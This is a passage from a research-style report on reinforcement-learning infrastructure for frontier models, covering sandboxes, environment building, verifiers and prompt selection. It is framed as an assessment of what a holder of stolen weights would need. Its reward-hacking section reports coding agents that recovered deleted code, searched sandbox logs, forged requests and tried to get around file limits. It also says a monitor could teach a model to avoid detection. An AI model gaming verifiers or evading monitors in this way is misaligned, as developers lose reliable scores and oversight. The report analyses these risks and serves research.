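| Sandman | Amazon | Containers | 11,858 at once, 3.1 million in two weeks |
| KwaiEnv | Kuaishou | Containers | Tens of thousands at once |
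| NeMo Gym, for Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | Containers | Hundreds at once |

One DSec unit could create all of K3's sandboxes in about 17 days, and Amazon's two-week total in one day. Sandman's peak also looks larger than it was, because the sandboxes it ran then had only a tenth of a virtual core and 128 megabytes of memory each. Its usual sandboxes have 20 times the processor capacity and 64 times the memory.

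Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, built KwaiEnv to make sandboxes work with many coding agents. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate modules for tasks, verifiers, agent software, sandboxes and rollout records. KwaiEnv intercepts the agent's network requests and sends them to the model under training. Kuaishou can therefore use products such as Claude Code without changing their code, and can record every exchange for the trainer.

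NVIDIA's system is the simplest of the five. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each software-engineering rollout starts a container, runs the open-source coding agent OpenHands, and runs the tests. The system uses SLURM, a standard scheduler for computing clusters, to manage its machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the model's training used 1.2 million rollouts across 21 types of environment. NVIDIA therefore trained a capable agentic model with far fewer sandboxes than DeepSeek runs, although it was not among the strongest models of its time.

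### What a newcomer can download or rent

AgentENV is the obvious starting point for running your own sandboxes. It is free, and kvcache-ai gives short instructions for installing it on a single Linux machine that supports virtual machines. Running it on many machines is harder. gmagazine reports that the machines need fast shared storage and that the documentation calls the software that coordinates them a prototype. According to codepointer, the repository contains no reinforcement learning code, so the user must connect AgentENV to a trainer.

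Some of DeepSeek's work is public too. Its shared file system is on GitHub, and the storage software for its microVMs is part of AgentENV. Huang and colleagues needed only 30 lines of new code to make Docker, the standard container software, combine separate layers. Amazon plans to release Sandman's main components. *LEGO-RL* describes a common interface for Docker, Kubernetes and rented containers, which would make it easier to switch platforms.

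E2B, Modal and Daytona rent sandboxes that software can create and control over the internet. *cua-speedrun* (2026) used Modal to test agents that operate desktop programs. An article on besthub describes a similar service from Alibaba Cloud, with microVMs that customers can pause and clone. AgentENV accepts commands written for E2B, so a team could start with E2B and later move to its own machines without rewriting its agents. The sandbox provider would see the tasks and the agent's commands, but the model's weights would stay on the customer's GPUs.

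A rented service may not be able to handle a large training job. Yan and colleagues at Amazon first used their own company's service, AgentCore Code Interpreter, which offered only one size of sandbox and didn't accept custom images. The default limit was 1,000 sandboxes at once, but a later set of runs needed up to 1,728 simultaneous rollouts. The team obtained higher limits on some requests, but rollouts still timed out when many sandboxes shut down together. They didn't test other companies' services, which may have higher limits.

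The best public evidence on price comes from the same team. Yan and colleagues used list prices for cloud machines to estimate that their sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. At that rate, a run with $1 million of GPU time would need $17,000 to $40,000 of sandbox capacity, plus the engineers to run it. A specialised sandbox company would probably charge more than these list prices. But Amazon was training a model with only 35 billion parameters. A much larger model needs more GPU time for each rollout, so sandboxes would probably be a smaller share of the cost.

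A simple system doesn't have to slow training much either. In the training steps that Yan and colleagues traced, waiting for a rollout's sandbox took at most 0.9% of the time, and waiting for fresh sandboxes to run the tests took another 4.5% to 6.8%. Preparing the test sandboxes in advance cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but it more than doubled the processor time that Amazon reserved for sandboxes, and training wasn't clearly faster.

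Reliability is harder to achieve. In one set of 39 training runs, 27 got a sandbox on 99.7% of attempts. Failures in a shared service affected the other 12 and lowered the overall rate to 69.5%, counting retries. Yan and colleagues list 41 operational problems and their causes, which would help another team avoid some of these problems.

Someone with stolen weights could fairly easily set up a few thousand sandboxes using public software. Reaching DeepSeek's scale would take more engineering, especially to coordinate the machines, store the images and recover interrupted rollouts. They would also need tasks to put in the sandboxes, and DSec used more than 155,000 task workspaces in one week.

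## Building and collecting training environments

Frontier developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of tasks in their sandboxes. Few teams could write that many by hand, so developers convert existing software, web pages and office work into environments. Models now do much of this conversion. Most of the methods are public, but the largest collections appear to be private.

### Inside a software-engineering environment

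Suppose an open-source calendar program rejected 29 February as a date. A user reported the bug, and a programmer fixed it in a pull request (a proposed change), which the project accepted. An environment built from this history starts with the code as it was just before the fix. All dependencies are already installed because the sandbox may have no internet access.

The agent gets an instruction, some tools and a limit. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model. The company's software-engineering agents could run commands and edit files, and had at most 200 turns per task.

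Hidden tests then determine whether the agent succeeded. Fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is fixed, so here they would include 29 February. Pass-to-pass tests check that other dates still work. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes an automated search for better agent software, used 495 environments of this kind. It kept only those whose hidden test failed before the accepted fix and passed after it. A test that passed from the start would reward an agent for doing nothing, and one that failed after the accepted fix might be impossible to pass.

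The original bug report often makes a poor instruction. If the hidden tests call a new function by name, an agent that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name will fail. Kuaishou therefore rewrites each instruction from the accepted fix and its tests, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The new version describes the problem, the required behaviour and any names the solution must use. Kuaishou also deletes the project's change history, where an agent could look up the answer.

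Other kinds of environment need different parts.

| | Bug fix | Mathematics problem | Web research | Office task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Code before the fix | A question | A question and the live web | A folder of documents |
| Tools | Command line, file editor | None needed | Search, open pages | Document and spreadsheet software |
| Scoring | Hidden tests | Known answer | Known answer | Correct cell values, or written criteria |

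Mathematics environments are the simplest to collect. Senghaas and colleagues used 21,200 problems, each little more than a question and an answer. Their web-research environment had 2,200 questions for reinforcement learning. It used the existing web instead of a purpose-built one, but web pages can change or disappear after someone writes a question about them.

Developers have to invent more of the material for a simulated workplace. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how MiniMax took occupations from public databases and generated tasks that people in those occupations might do. Each task came with supporting documents, several versions of the request and a description of the file the agent should produce.

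### Mining code repositories

Developers get most of their bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, the main site for open-source code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a search through millions of bug reports and their fixes, and lists 24,667 coding tasks for reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* reports more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, and Kuaishou reports more than 100,000 in 12.

The main difficulty is getting someone else's old software to run. At Kuaishou, one agent writes a script that installs the program and runs its tests, and a second agent tries the script in a clean sandbox. Because a command can finish without an error even if it never ran the intended tests, the second agent reads the detailed test results. It accepts the environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gets the same results each time.

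Kuaishou raised its success rate at building environments from 16.5% to 57.2% by giving the agents templates and examples of earlier successes. At the higher rate, building 100,000 environments takes about 175,000 attempts instead of about 606,000.

Repairing failed environments also raises the success rate. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, which uses a model to build environments from Python projects. In a test on 500 projects, it built valid environments for 33.8% at the first attempt and 69.4% after up to three repairs. These rates aren't directly comparable with Kuaishou's, because RepoFactory had already excluded very large projects and any that needed outside services.

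MiniMax gets several tasks from one pull request. It adds more bugs, merges neighbouring changes into a longer task, or reverses the task so that the agent must write a test that detects the bug. MiniMax also turned questions from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, into command-line tasks. A model removed hints from the questions, and MiniMax favoured the versions that other models solved less often.

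### Deleting a feature and asking for it back

Mining depends on a programmer having already made a suitable change, but feature deletion needs only a program with good tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how an agent removes a feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature and is scored on the tests that covered it.

Cursor adopted such methods because Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but Cursor does not report the number of tasks for either model or the share of tasks it rejected.

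The typical fault is that traces of the deleted code survive. In one case, Composer found a file left by a type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it reconstructed a missing interface from compiled Java code. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring agents. A builder can easily delete source files and version history, but may not know about every tool that keeps its own copy of the code.

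RepoFactory deletes all of a project's code and gives the agent a description from which to rewrite it, typically about 4,200 lines in 26 files. *ProgramGym* (2026) describes a similar exercise with compiled programs. That exercise began with 30,459 candidate projects.

### Generating tools and tasks

Models can also generate the tools and the tasks. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and used a model to create over 20,000 more. Moonshot then generated thousands of agents with different combinations of tools, along with tasks that had written success criteria. A model played the user, and a simulator made up the result of each tool call.

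Simulation takes few resources, but a simulated tool may return output that no real tool would. Moonshot used these tasks for supervised fine-tuning, and used real sandboxes where realism mattered most, particularly for code.

DeepSeek had an agent build working tools, which produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 tasks per environment. In *Agent-World* (2026), agents gather real data from the web into databases, and a coding agent writes and tests tools for using the databases.

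Kuaishou generated millions of tool-use tasks and kept just over 100,000, which means it rejected more than 90% if "millions" means at least two million. Early faults included task files that broke the required format, calls to functions that didn't exist, and records of agents' work that contradicted the stored data. Building the tools was more reliable. When Kuaishou built them from descriptions that an open-source community had already checked, more than 90% of the conversions worked.

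### Converting real work

Real sessions show what a model gets wrong for its users. DeepSeek used no prompts from user interactions for V3.2's search and coding tasks. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it was turning failures that employees reported into environments. Cursor imitates sessions from its own product.

MiniMax makes the largest claim. In its announcement of M2.5, the company says that most of the tasks its staff perform have become training environments, and that "hundreds of thousands" of such environments exist. It seems unlikely that all of them came from the company's own work, as a literal reading implies, because *The MiniMax-M2 Series* traces the company's software-engineering environments to public GitHub projects. Neither MiniMax nor DeepSeek gives a rejection rate for converted sessions.

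A session is harder to convert into a training environment than a pull request because it usually has no tests and the files may have changed since. Someone with stolen weights would also lack the developer's session records, and would need their own staff or users to produce new ones.

### What anyone can download

Prime Intellect announced a public library of environments in August 2025 (*Environments Hub*, 2025). By October, outside contributors had added more than 400 environments and tests, according to the company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). In February 2026, the company connected the library to a paid training service (*Introducing Lab*, 2026).

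Contributors write these environments with verifiers, a free software library. Each environment is a package with tasks, a procedure for running a rollout, one or more scoring functions, and a function that loads the environment. A trainer can use a new package without changes to its own code. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym and OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, serve a similar purpose.

One package can contain thousands of tasks. Senghaas and colleagues at Prime Intellect used five packages with about 73,000 tasks, covering mathematics, coding, science, logic and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 85,000 agentic tasks in four groups. Most of Prime Intellect's tasks are questions with a single answer, which are much easier to collect than agentic tasks.

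Public software-engineering sets are also large. *SWE-MiniSandbox* lists SWE-Gym, with about 2,400 tasks, and SWE-smith, with 50,000. SWE-Gym needs a separate image for every task and takes up 6 terabytes, about 2.5 gigabytes per task. SWE-smith's tasks share images, so they average only 6 megabytes each.

RepoFactory's developers provide the best evidence on the quality of these sets. They had one strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempt tasks from each of seven sets, then fine-tuned copies of a 35-billion-parameter model on the records of those attempts. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test repairs to existing software, and NL2Repo tests building a whole project.

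| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | NL2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 42.4% | 23.8% |
| SWE-rebench | 68.8% | 42.0% | 23.1% |
| OpenSWE | 64.6% | 40.5% | 25.2% |
| SWE-rebench-v2 | 62.4% | 36.8% | 24.0% |
| R2E | 62.0% | 40.5% | 22.6% |
| SWE-smith | 59.4% | 39.0% | 22.6% |
| ScaleSWE | 56.2% | 40.9% | 24.0% |
| RepoFactory | 72.2% | 47.6% | 46.4% |

Five of the six older sets made the model worse on SWE-bench Verified, and all six made it worse on SWE-bench Pro. The tasks may not be to blame, because the model was imitating another model's work, which can disturb skills it already has. Reinforcement learning would have used its own attempts. RepoFactory's developers also had an interest in the result, and NL2Repo closely resembles their own tasks. Still, the comparison suggests that a large public set may do little for a model that has already had extensive training,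 as a stolen frontier model would have.

### Which counts are comparable

The earlier figure of more than 100,000 environments and scaffolds (MiniMax's word for harnesses) comes from *Forge*, MiniMax's post about its training system. The post reports only hundreds of types of scaffold, so nearly all of the 100,000 must be environments, unless MiniMax counted each pairing of environment and scaffold separately.

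| Collection | Published count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, coding | Over 200,000 | "Real-world environments", not defined |
| MiniMax, Forge | Over 100,000 | Scaffolds and environments together |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Over 100,000 | Repository environments with tests |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | Bugs that a model put into real code |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, coding | 24,667 | Tasks from real bug reports and fixes |
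| RepoFactory | 10,159 | Whole projects to rebuild |
| GLM-5 | Over 10,000 | Environments from real bug reports and fixes |
| SWE-Gym | About 2,400 | Software-engineering tasks |
| Environments Hub, October 2025 | Over 400 | Packages, including some for testing only |

The figures for KAT-Coder-V2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 are roughly comparable, since each mainly counts changes to real programs with tests that check them. A RepoFactory project is a much bigger task than fixing a single bug. MiniMax's figure of 200,000 may include several variants of the same pull request, which would inflate it relative to the others.

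### Matching the training harness to the product

The harness determines how the model asks for a tool, how much of the earlier work it can see, and when it stops to check its progress. A model trained in only one harness may come to depend on these details. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes three ways this happens:

- The model keeps using the old format for tool calls, so a new harness can't read them.
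- It expects earlier messages in a certain order and does worse when the order changes.
- It relies on the harness to tell it when to reflect or stop, and plans poorly without those prompts.

To address this, Kuaishou trains in several harnesses, from the simple mini-swe-agent to full products such as Claude Code and Codex. It also renames tools, reformats their output and introduces faults such as missing packages, so that the model learns to recover.

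MiniMax found that M2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified varied with the harness, from 80.2% in Claude Code and 79.7% in Droid to 76.1% in OpenCode. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also scored three points lower in OpenCode than in Droid, so most of M2.5's gap between those two harnesses probably reflects OpenCode itself. MiniMax presents these scores as evidence that M2.5 performs well in unfamiliar harnesses, but *Forge* describes training with an OpenCode agent, so OpenCode may have been familiar.

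A stolen model would have been trained to work in its developer's harness. If the developer sells a coding agent that runs on customers' computers, the holder could download it and connect it to the stolen model, much as Kuaishou connects Claude Code to its own model. An internal harness would be harder to reproduce. The holder could instead train the model in a new one, though some early rollouts would fail only because the model had not been trained on the new format.

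### Can a strong model write its own environments?

AI agents can largely build coding environments themselves. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 set up the coding environments that DeepSeek used to train V3.2. For V4.1-Flash, one agent builds the environment, several others attempt the task, and another inspects their work for errors, mismatched instructions and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems found, and the environment goes through the checks again.

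RepoFactory provides a more detailed test. Qwen3.8-Max built all 10,159 environments and revised them to increase a score:

Q = A × C × S

*A* is 1 if the finished project earns full marks and the untouched workspace earns none, and 0 otherwise. *C* measures how closely the program's parts depend on each other. It is the share of all ordered pairs of functions in which the first can reach the second through a chain of calls. *S* measures the amount of work:

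S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of direct dependencies) − 2

A project with 4,200 lines and nine dependencies has S = 3.62 + 1 − 2 = 2.62. If 5% of its function pairs are connected, C is 0.05 and Q is about 0.13. The builder can calculate this in moments, while a model might take hours to attempt the task.

Training on the revised environments raised the smaller model's NL2Repo score from 23.8% to 46.4%, compared with 41.3% without the revisions. But the smaller model was imitating Qwen3.8-Max, which scores 55.9% on the same test, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve by training on tasks it wrote itself.

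The validity check confirms only that the original project passes, not that the description tells an agent enough to rebuild it. After five attempts at each of the 10,159 environments, only 5,577 had produced a record good enough to use for training. Some of the rest may have been too hard and others faulty.

People still contributed a great deal to these systems. RepoFactory began with programs and tests that human programmers had written. For tasks with no existing tests, such as building an application from scratch, MiniMax's engineers wrote the request templates and scoring criteria. For office work, MiniMax brought in senior professionals in finance, law and the social sciences to design requirements and help define standards.

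People also had to find faults in the surrounding system. An early audit at Kuaishou found that the sandbox had caused failures in about 16% of rollouts. The engineers had blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. One group of bugs gave verifiers the wrong settings and corrupted the results of 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

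A competent team could probably use a stolen frontier model to turn public code into tens of thousands of environments, but it would need engineers to audit them. For environments in law, finance or office work, the team would also have to employ people who can tell a good result from one that only looks good, or hire them through a supplier.

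## Verifiers, reward models and reward hacking

A large run can produce thousands of rollouts per step, far too many for people to read, so developers have to encode human judgement in software that scores them. How far developers can trust the scores depends mostly on how much of a rollout's quality a program can check.

### Six ways to score a rollout

The simplest verifier extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored one. It may reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. At least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are right.

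A mathematics checker's settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equal to the stored answer but written differently. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step, including the conclusion, follows from the earlier ones. NVIDIA used an environment of this kind to train Nemotron 3 Super. The weak point is the statement the model has to prove. Suppose a task asks for a proof that some prime number is larger than 100, but the person translating it into Lean left out "prime". The model can then prove the statement with 102, and the checker will accept the proof because it is valid. Gupta and Joshi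 cite an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five formal benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

Unit tests run a program only on chosen inputs, so they can miss mistakes on other inputs. In the earlier example of a calendar program that rejected 29 February, a test for 2024 alone would pass a fix that allows the date in every year. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests. But when a model wrote extra tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

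Many instructions have no test, but a model can judge the rollout against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Suppose a user asks for a 200-word summary in a formal tone. In a system like the one *Kimi K2* describes, a program would check the length and a model would judge the tone. Moonshot also added a check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

A trained reward model learns from people's preferences. For example, it should score two accurate replies to a customer's complaint by which one people would prefer. Older reward models output only a number, while a generative reward model writes out an assessment first. NVIDIA trained a generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Super on public and newly collected preference data. This reward model also follows written principles, which let NVIDIA guide the policy's behaviour on subjects such as safety.

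For V4, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company also trains the policy's judging with reinforcement learning, so the model learns to answer and to judge in the same run. This required only a small, varied set of human annotations.

Kimi K2 also judges its own work, but by comparing answers in pairs. For a creative writing prompt, K2 writes several responses, compares them against a set of rubrics, and ranks them. Some rubrics describe general qualities such as clarity, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of prompt. Two more are meant to prevent reward hacking by forbidding a response from opening with praise for the user or the question, or from explaining why it is good. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour confident answers even when the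 question is uncertain.

The errors differ in direction as well as in size. Gupta and Joshi collected these rates:

| Checker and test | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Model judge, same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on artificially altered answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

### Small error rates on hard tasks

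Suppose a verifier accepts 98% of right rollouts and 5% of wrong ones. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, 1,000 rollouts include 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 98 of the right rollouts and 45 of the wrong ones, so the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong is

45 / (98 + 45) ≈ 31%

On a harder task, with a success rate of 1%, the share rises to about 83%.

| Success rate | Right and accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong but accepted, per 1,000 | Share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong |
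|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 25 | 5% |
| 10% | 98 | 45 | 31% |
| 1% | 9.8 | 49.5 | 83% |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows, but the rewards get worse because there are more wrong rollouts for it to accept by mistake. The model judge in the earlier table would do much worse than this imaginary verifier. At a success rate of 10%, about 78% of the rollouts it rewarded would be wrong. A strong model learns little from easy tasks, so a holder of stolen frontier weights would need verifiers that work well on hard ones.

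Even a share of 83% doesn't necessarily ruin training. If the mistakes are random, a right rollout still has a 98% chance of a reward and a wrong one only 5%, so the average update favours right rollouts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures this advantage as

J = share of right rollouts accepted − share of wrong rollouts accepted

which here is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. The theory predicts that a model learns if J is above zero, drifts if it is exactly zero and collapses if it is below zero. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the same boundary.

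Some models tolerate many random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

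The pattern of the errors also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs. Its best score, roughly the share of unit tests passed, was 0.900 with correct rewards. Reversing the results for 10% of individual rollouts lowered this to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Reversing a whole group reverses all its advantages, so that group pushes the model the wrong way, but the other 90% of groups still push it the right way. Reversing one rollout also changes the group average, which distorts the advantages of all the others. Most of these settings had only a few training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

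### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Now suppose that all the wrong rollouts the verifier accepts use the same trick. On the task with a 1% success rate, about 50 of every 1,000 rollouts would use it and 10 would be right. The verifier's error rate hasn't changed, but the trick is five times as common as the right method and earns a reward every time. Training would make the trick even more common.

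In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier for a set of arithmetic tasks also accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. A fault does the most damage when the model already triggers it fairly often and gains a lot by doing so.

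Model judges have many faults of this kind. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase was enough to make some judges accept an answer. On average, such phrases fooled a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge 80.6% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. In a training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

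Some loose tests cause less trouble. In one study, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. The model apparently passed some tests with wrong programs but did not learn a trick to use in place of real solutions.

### Running the judges

Comparing answers and running tests require only CPUs, but a model judge needs GPUs, and its workload is irregular because rollouts finish in bursts. If the judge shares GPUs with the inference engine, the two compete for memory. Separate GPUs avoid this but may sit nearly idle. Gao and colleagues reserved four of 32 GPUs for a judge with 7 billion parameters, and those four GPUs averaged only 7.4% utilization.

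RollArt, their training system, can instead send rollouts to a serverless platform, a shared service that provides GPUs only when requests arrive. This works because the judge's weights stay fixed during training, so any copy of the judge can score any rollout. In a test with three mathematics jobs, the change raised the utilization of the judge's GPUs from 6% to 88% and cut rollout time from 158 seconds to 77. The serverless GPUs were additional hardware, and most of the speed-up probably came from reassigning the four GPUs that had run the judge, which doubled the number generating rollouts.

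Judging many rollouts together uses a GPU more efficiently, but waiting to fill a batch delays the scores. As soon as a rollout finishes, RollArt sends it to a serverless platform for scoring, so scoring overlaps with the generation of other rollouts. Sending a rollout added 0.01 seconds on average and 2.1 seconds at most, not counting the time the judge took to score it.

A judge can also be larger than the policy. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a policy with 120 billion parameters and a judge built from a Qwen model with 235 billion. NVIDIA ran the judge, the trainer, the inference engine and the environments on one cluster under a common scheduler. Each environment computes its rewards through the same interface, so the trainer handles scores the same way whether they come from a test or a model. NVIDIA published no figures for the judge's utilization or delay.

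A separate judge would be a serious expense at frontier scale. For example, a second copy of K3 used only for judging would need at least 64 more accelerators. If the policy judges its own work, the existing inference engines can do the scoring, but this leaves them less time to generate rollouts.

### Finding and repairing exploits

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward by exploiting a fault in the verifier. The model does not need to intend to cheat, because training makes any rollout that earns reward through the fault more likely. The habits it learns may also affect its behavior outside the training task.

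In Composer 2.5's feature-deletion tasks, the tests could show that a missing feature worked again, but not whether the model had rebuilt it from scratch or found a shortcut. Cursor reports that Composer found more sophisticated shortcuts as it became more capable. Huang and colleagues describe similar problems in DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform.

| What the model did | How the developer noticed | Repair |
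|---|---|---|
| Composer recovered deleted code from a type-checking cache and compiled Java files, as described earlier | Automated monitoring agents | Not published |
| DeepSeek's agents searched sandbox logs for answers and tried to forge requests to the sandbox software | Not published | Limits on the files and internal connections that agents can use |
| An agent tried to get around those limits by exchanging the contents of two files | The attempt shut down the file system | Not published |
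| DeepSeek's agents looked for existing solutions on package sites and mirrors | Not published | A list of permitted sites for each task |

Deleting the type-checking cache would prevent one of Composer's shortcuts. The other is harder to prevent because the program may not run without the compiled Java code.

DeepSeek's file limits apply even when an agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox. The platform can change the list of permitted sites during a task, for example to allow downloads during setup and block them later. To keep answers out of finished environments, DeepSeek uses separate accounts for the agents that build them and deletes leftover data before saving the image. Huang and colleagues say these controls solve only part of the problem, and that checking the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved the task as intended.

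A developer also has to watch how the model reaches its result. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for shortcuts while a model is writing code. Its designers trained it to recognise failed attempts as well as successful ones, because training should discourage both. The monitor adds little computation and can be used to lower the reward during training. However, using it to lower the reward would make it part of the scoring system, so a model might learn to avoid detection instead of giving up the shortcut.

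### The stolen model as its own judge

A holder of stolen weights could avoid the expense of building a reward model by having the stolen model judge its own outputs. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 show that this is possible in large training runs. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the method with robust scoring and superior performance, but reports no measurements comparing it with a separate judge.

A judge's ability seems to matter a lot. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached only 0.704, still well above its starting score of 0.487. Each result comes from a single run, and neither judge was a copy of the policy. A stolen frontier model would be a much better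 judge than either, but it would also have to assess the work of a much more capable policy.

Judges without an answer key make more mistakes when they grade stronger models or harder problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If the 17% and 49% rates applied to the same task, the judge would accept 51% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones. J, the difference between those two acceptance rates, would be −0.32, and the model would learn to give wrong answers.

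Adding more judge models may not help much. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so heavily that together they were worth about two independent votes. When a model judges its own answers, the judge and the writer probably share even more blind spots.

Moonshot addressed this by continuing to train K2's judging ability on tasks whose answers a program can check. It had also used human preference data, some of it collected in-house, to prepare K2 for judging. A holder who copied this approach wouldn't need a separate reward model, but would still need rubrics and a supply of tasks with reliable answers. The stolen model would have a head start if its developer had trained it as a judge, as DeepSeek did with V4.

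### What a holder would have to replace

The verifier code would be the easiest part to replace. Checkers for mathematics and formal proofs are public, and NVIDIA has released most of the reinforcement learning environments it used for Nemotron 3 Super. The holder would still have to test each checker on the stolen model's answers, because a checker that works on one model's output may reject another model's notation.

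Reward models are also replaceable. NVIDIA has released the 235-billion-parameter judge as well, so a holder could use it without training anything. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training custom judges from open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 32 A100 GPUs and 1,200 training steps. Anyone who could train a frontier model would have ample resources for this, but the method also needs people to write critiques for the judge to learn from. A judge that size may also be too weak to assess frontier work in specialised fields.

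The record of past exploits would be harder to recover. Developers publish a few striking examples, but most of their repairs are probably scattered through private verifier code, sandbox settings and rejected tasks. A developer can fix many exploitable faults while its model is still fairly weak. The holder would start with new verifiers and a frontier model already capable of the sophisticated shortcuts that Composer found only as it improved. Training against repaired verifiers may have made the stolen model less likely to look for shortcuts, but no published test shows how well this effect would last in unfamiliar environments.

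The holder could use the stolen model to search each environment for exploits before training on it, and to monitor rollouts during training. People would still need to read a sample of successful rollouts, especially after a sudden rise in reward. If they missed an exploit, they might have to return to an earlier checkpoint and redo the training from there.

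## Choosing prompts of the right difficulty

Even a perfect verifier provides no training signal when every attempt at a task gets the same score. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The right tasks change as the model improves, and a stolen frontier model would probably already solve most public tasks.

### The chance that a group is useful

Suppose a model has a pass rate of *p* on a task and makes *G* independent attempts. The chance that all of them pass is pᴳ, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᴳ. In both cases every advantage is zero. The chance of a useful group, with at least one pass and one failure, is what remains:

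chance of a useful group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With groups of eight, the formula gives these results:

| Pass rate | Chance of a useful group | Wasted rollouts per 1,000 | Rollouts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 | 8 |
| 20% or 80% | 83.2% | 168 | 10 |
| 5% or 95% | 33.7% | 663 | 24 |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 923 | 104 |

Larger groups are more likely to be useful, but they don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to get each useful group. At a 1% pass rate, doubling the group size to 16 rollouts raises the chance of a useful group to 14.9%, but each useful group then takes an average of 108 rollouts instead of 104.

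A pool's average pass rate can also mislead. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the average is 50%, but no group is useful.

The formula assumes that rewards depend only on whether the answer is right. Cursor also rewards good coding style and penalises unnecessary length, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Eight correct rollouts can therefore still teach its model to write neater code or finish sooner, though not to solve harder problems.

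### Building a prompt pool

Developers usually start with far more tasks than they will use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a pool of tasks from public collections and competition archives, along with generated problems such as arithmetic on 11- to 13-digit numbers.

Developers then remove duplicates and decontaminate the data, which means removing any overlap with the tests that will measure the model's progress. For Ring-1T's fine-tuning data, *Every Step Evolves* describes a search for exact matches with test questions. Such a search can miss a reworded question, so some developers remove whole categories. Step 3.5 Flash's developers excluded every problem from competitions held between 2024 and 2026. Upstage removed agent records from any code repository that appears in three SWE-bench tests, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*. Someone with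 stolen weights would also need clean tests to know whether the training was working, though they might not care about publishing honest scores.

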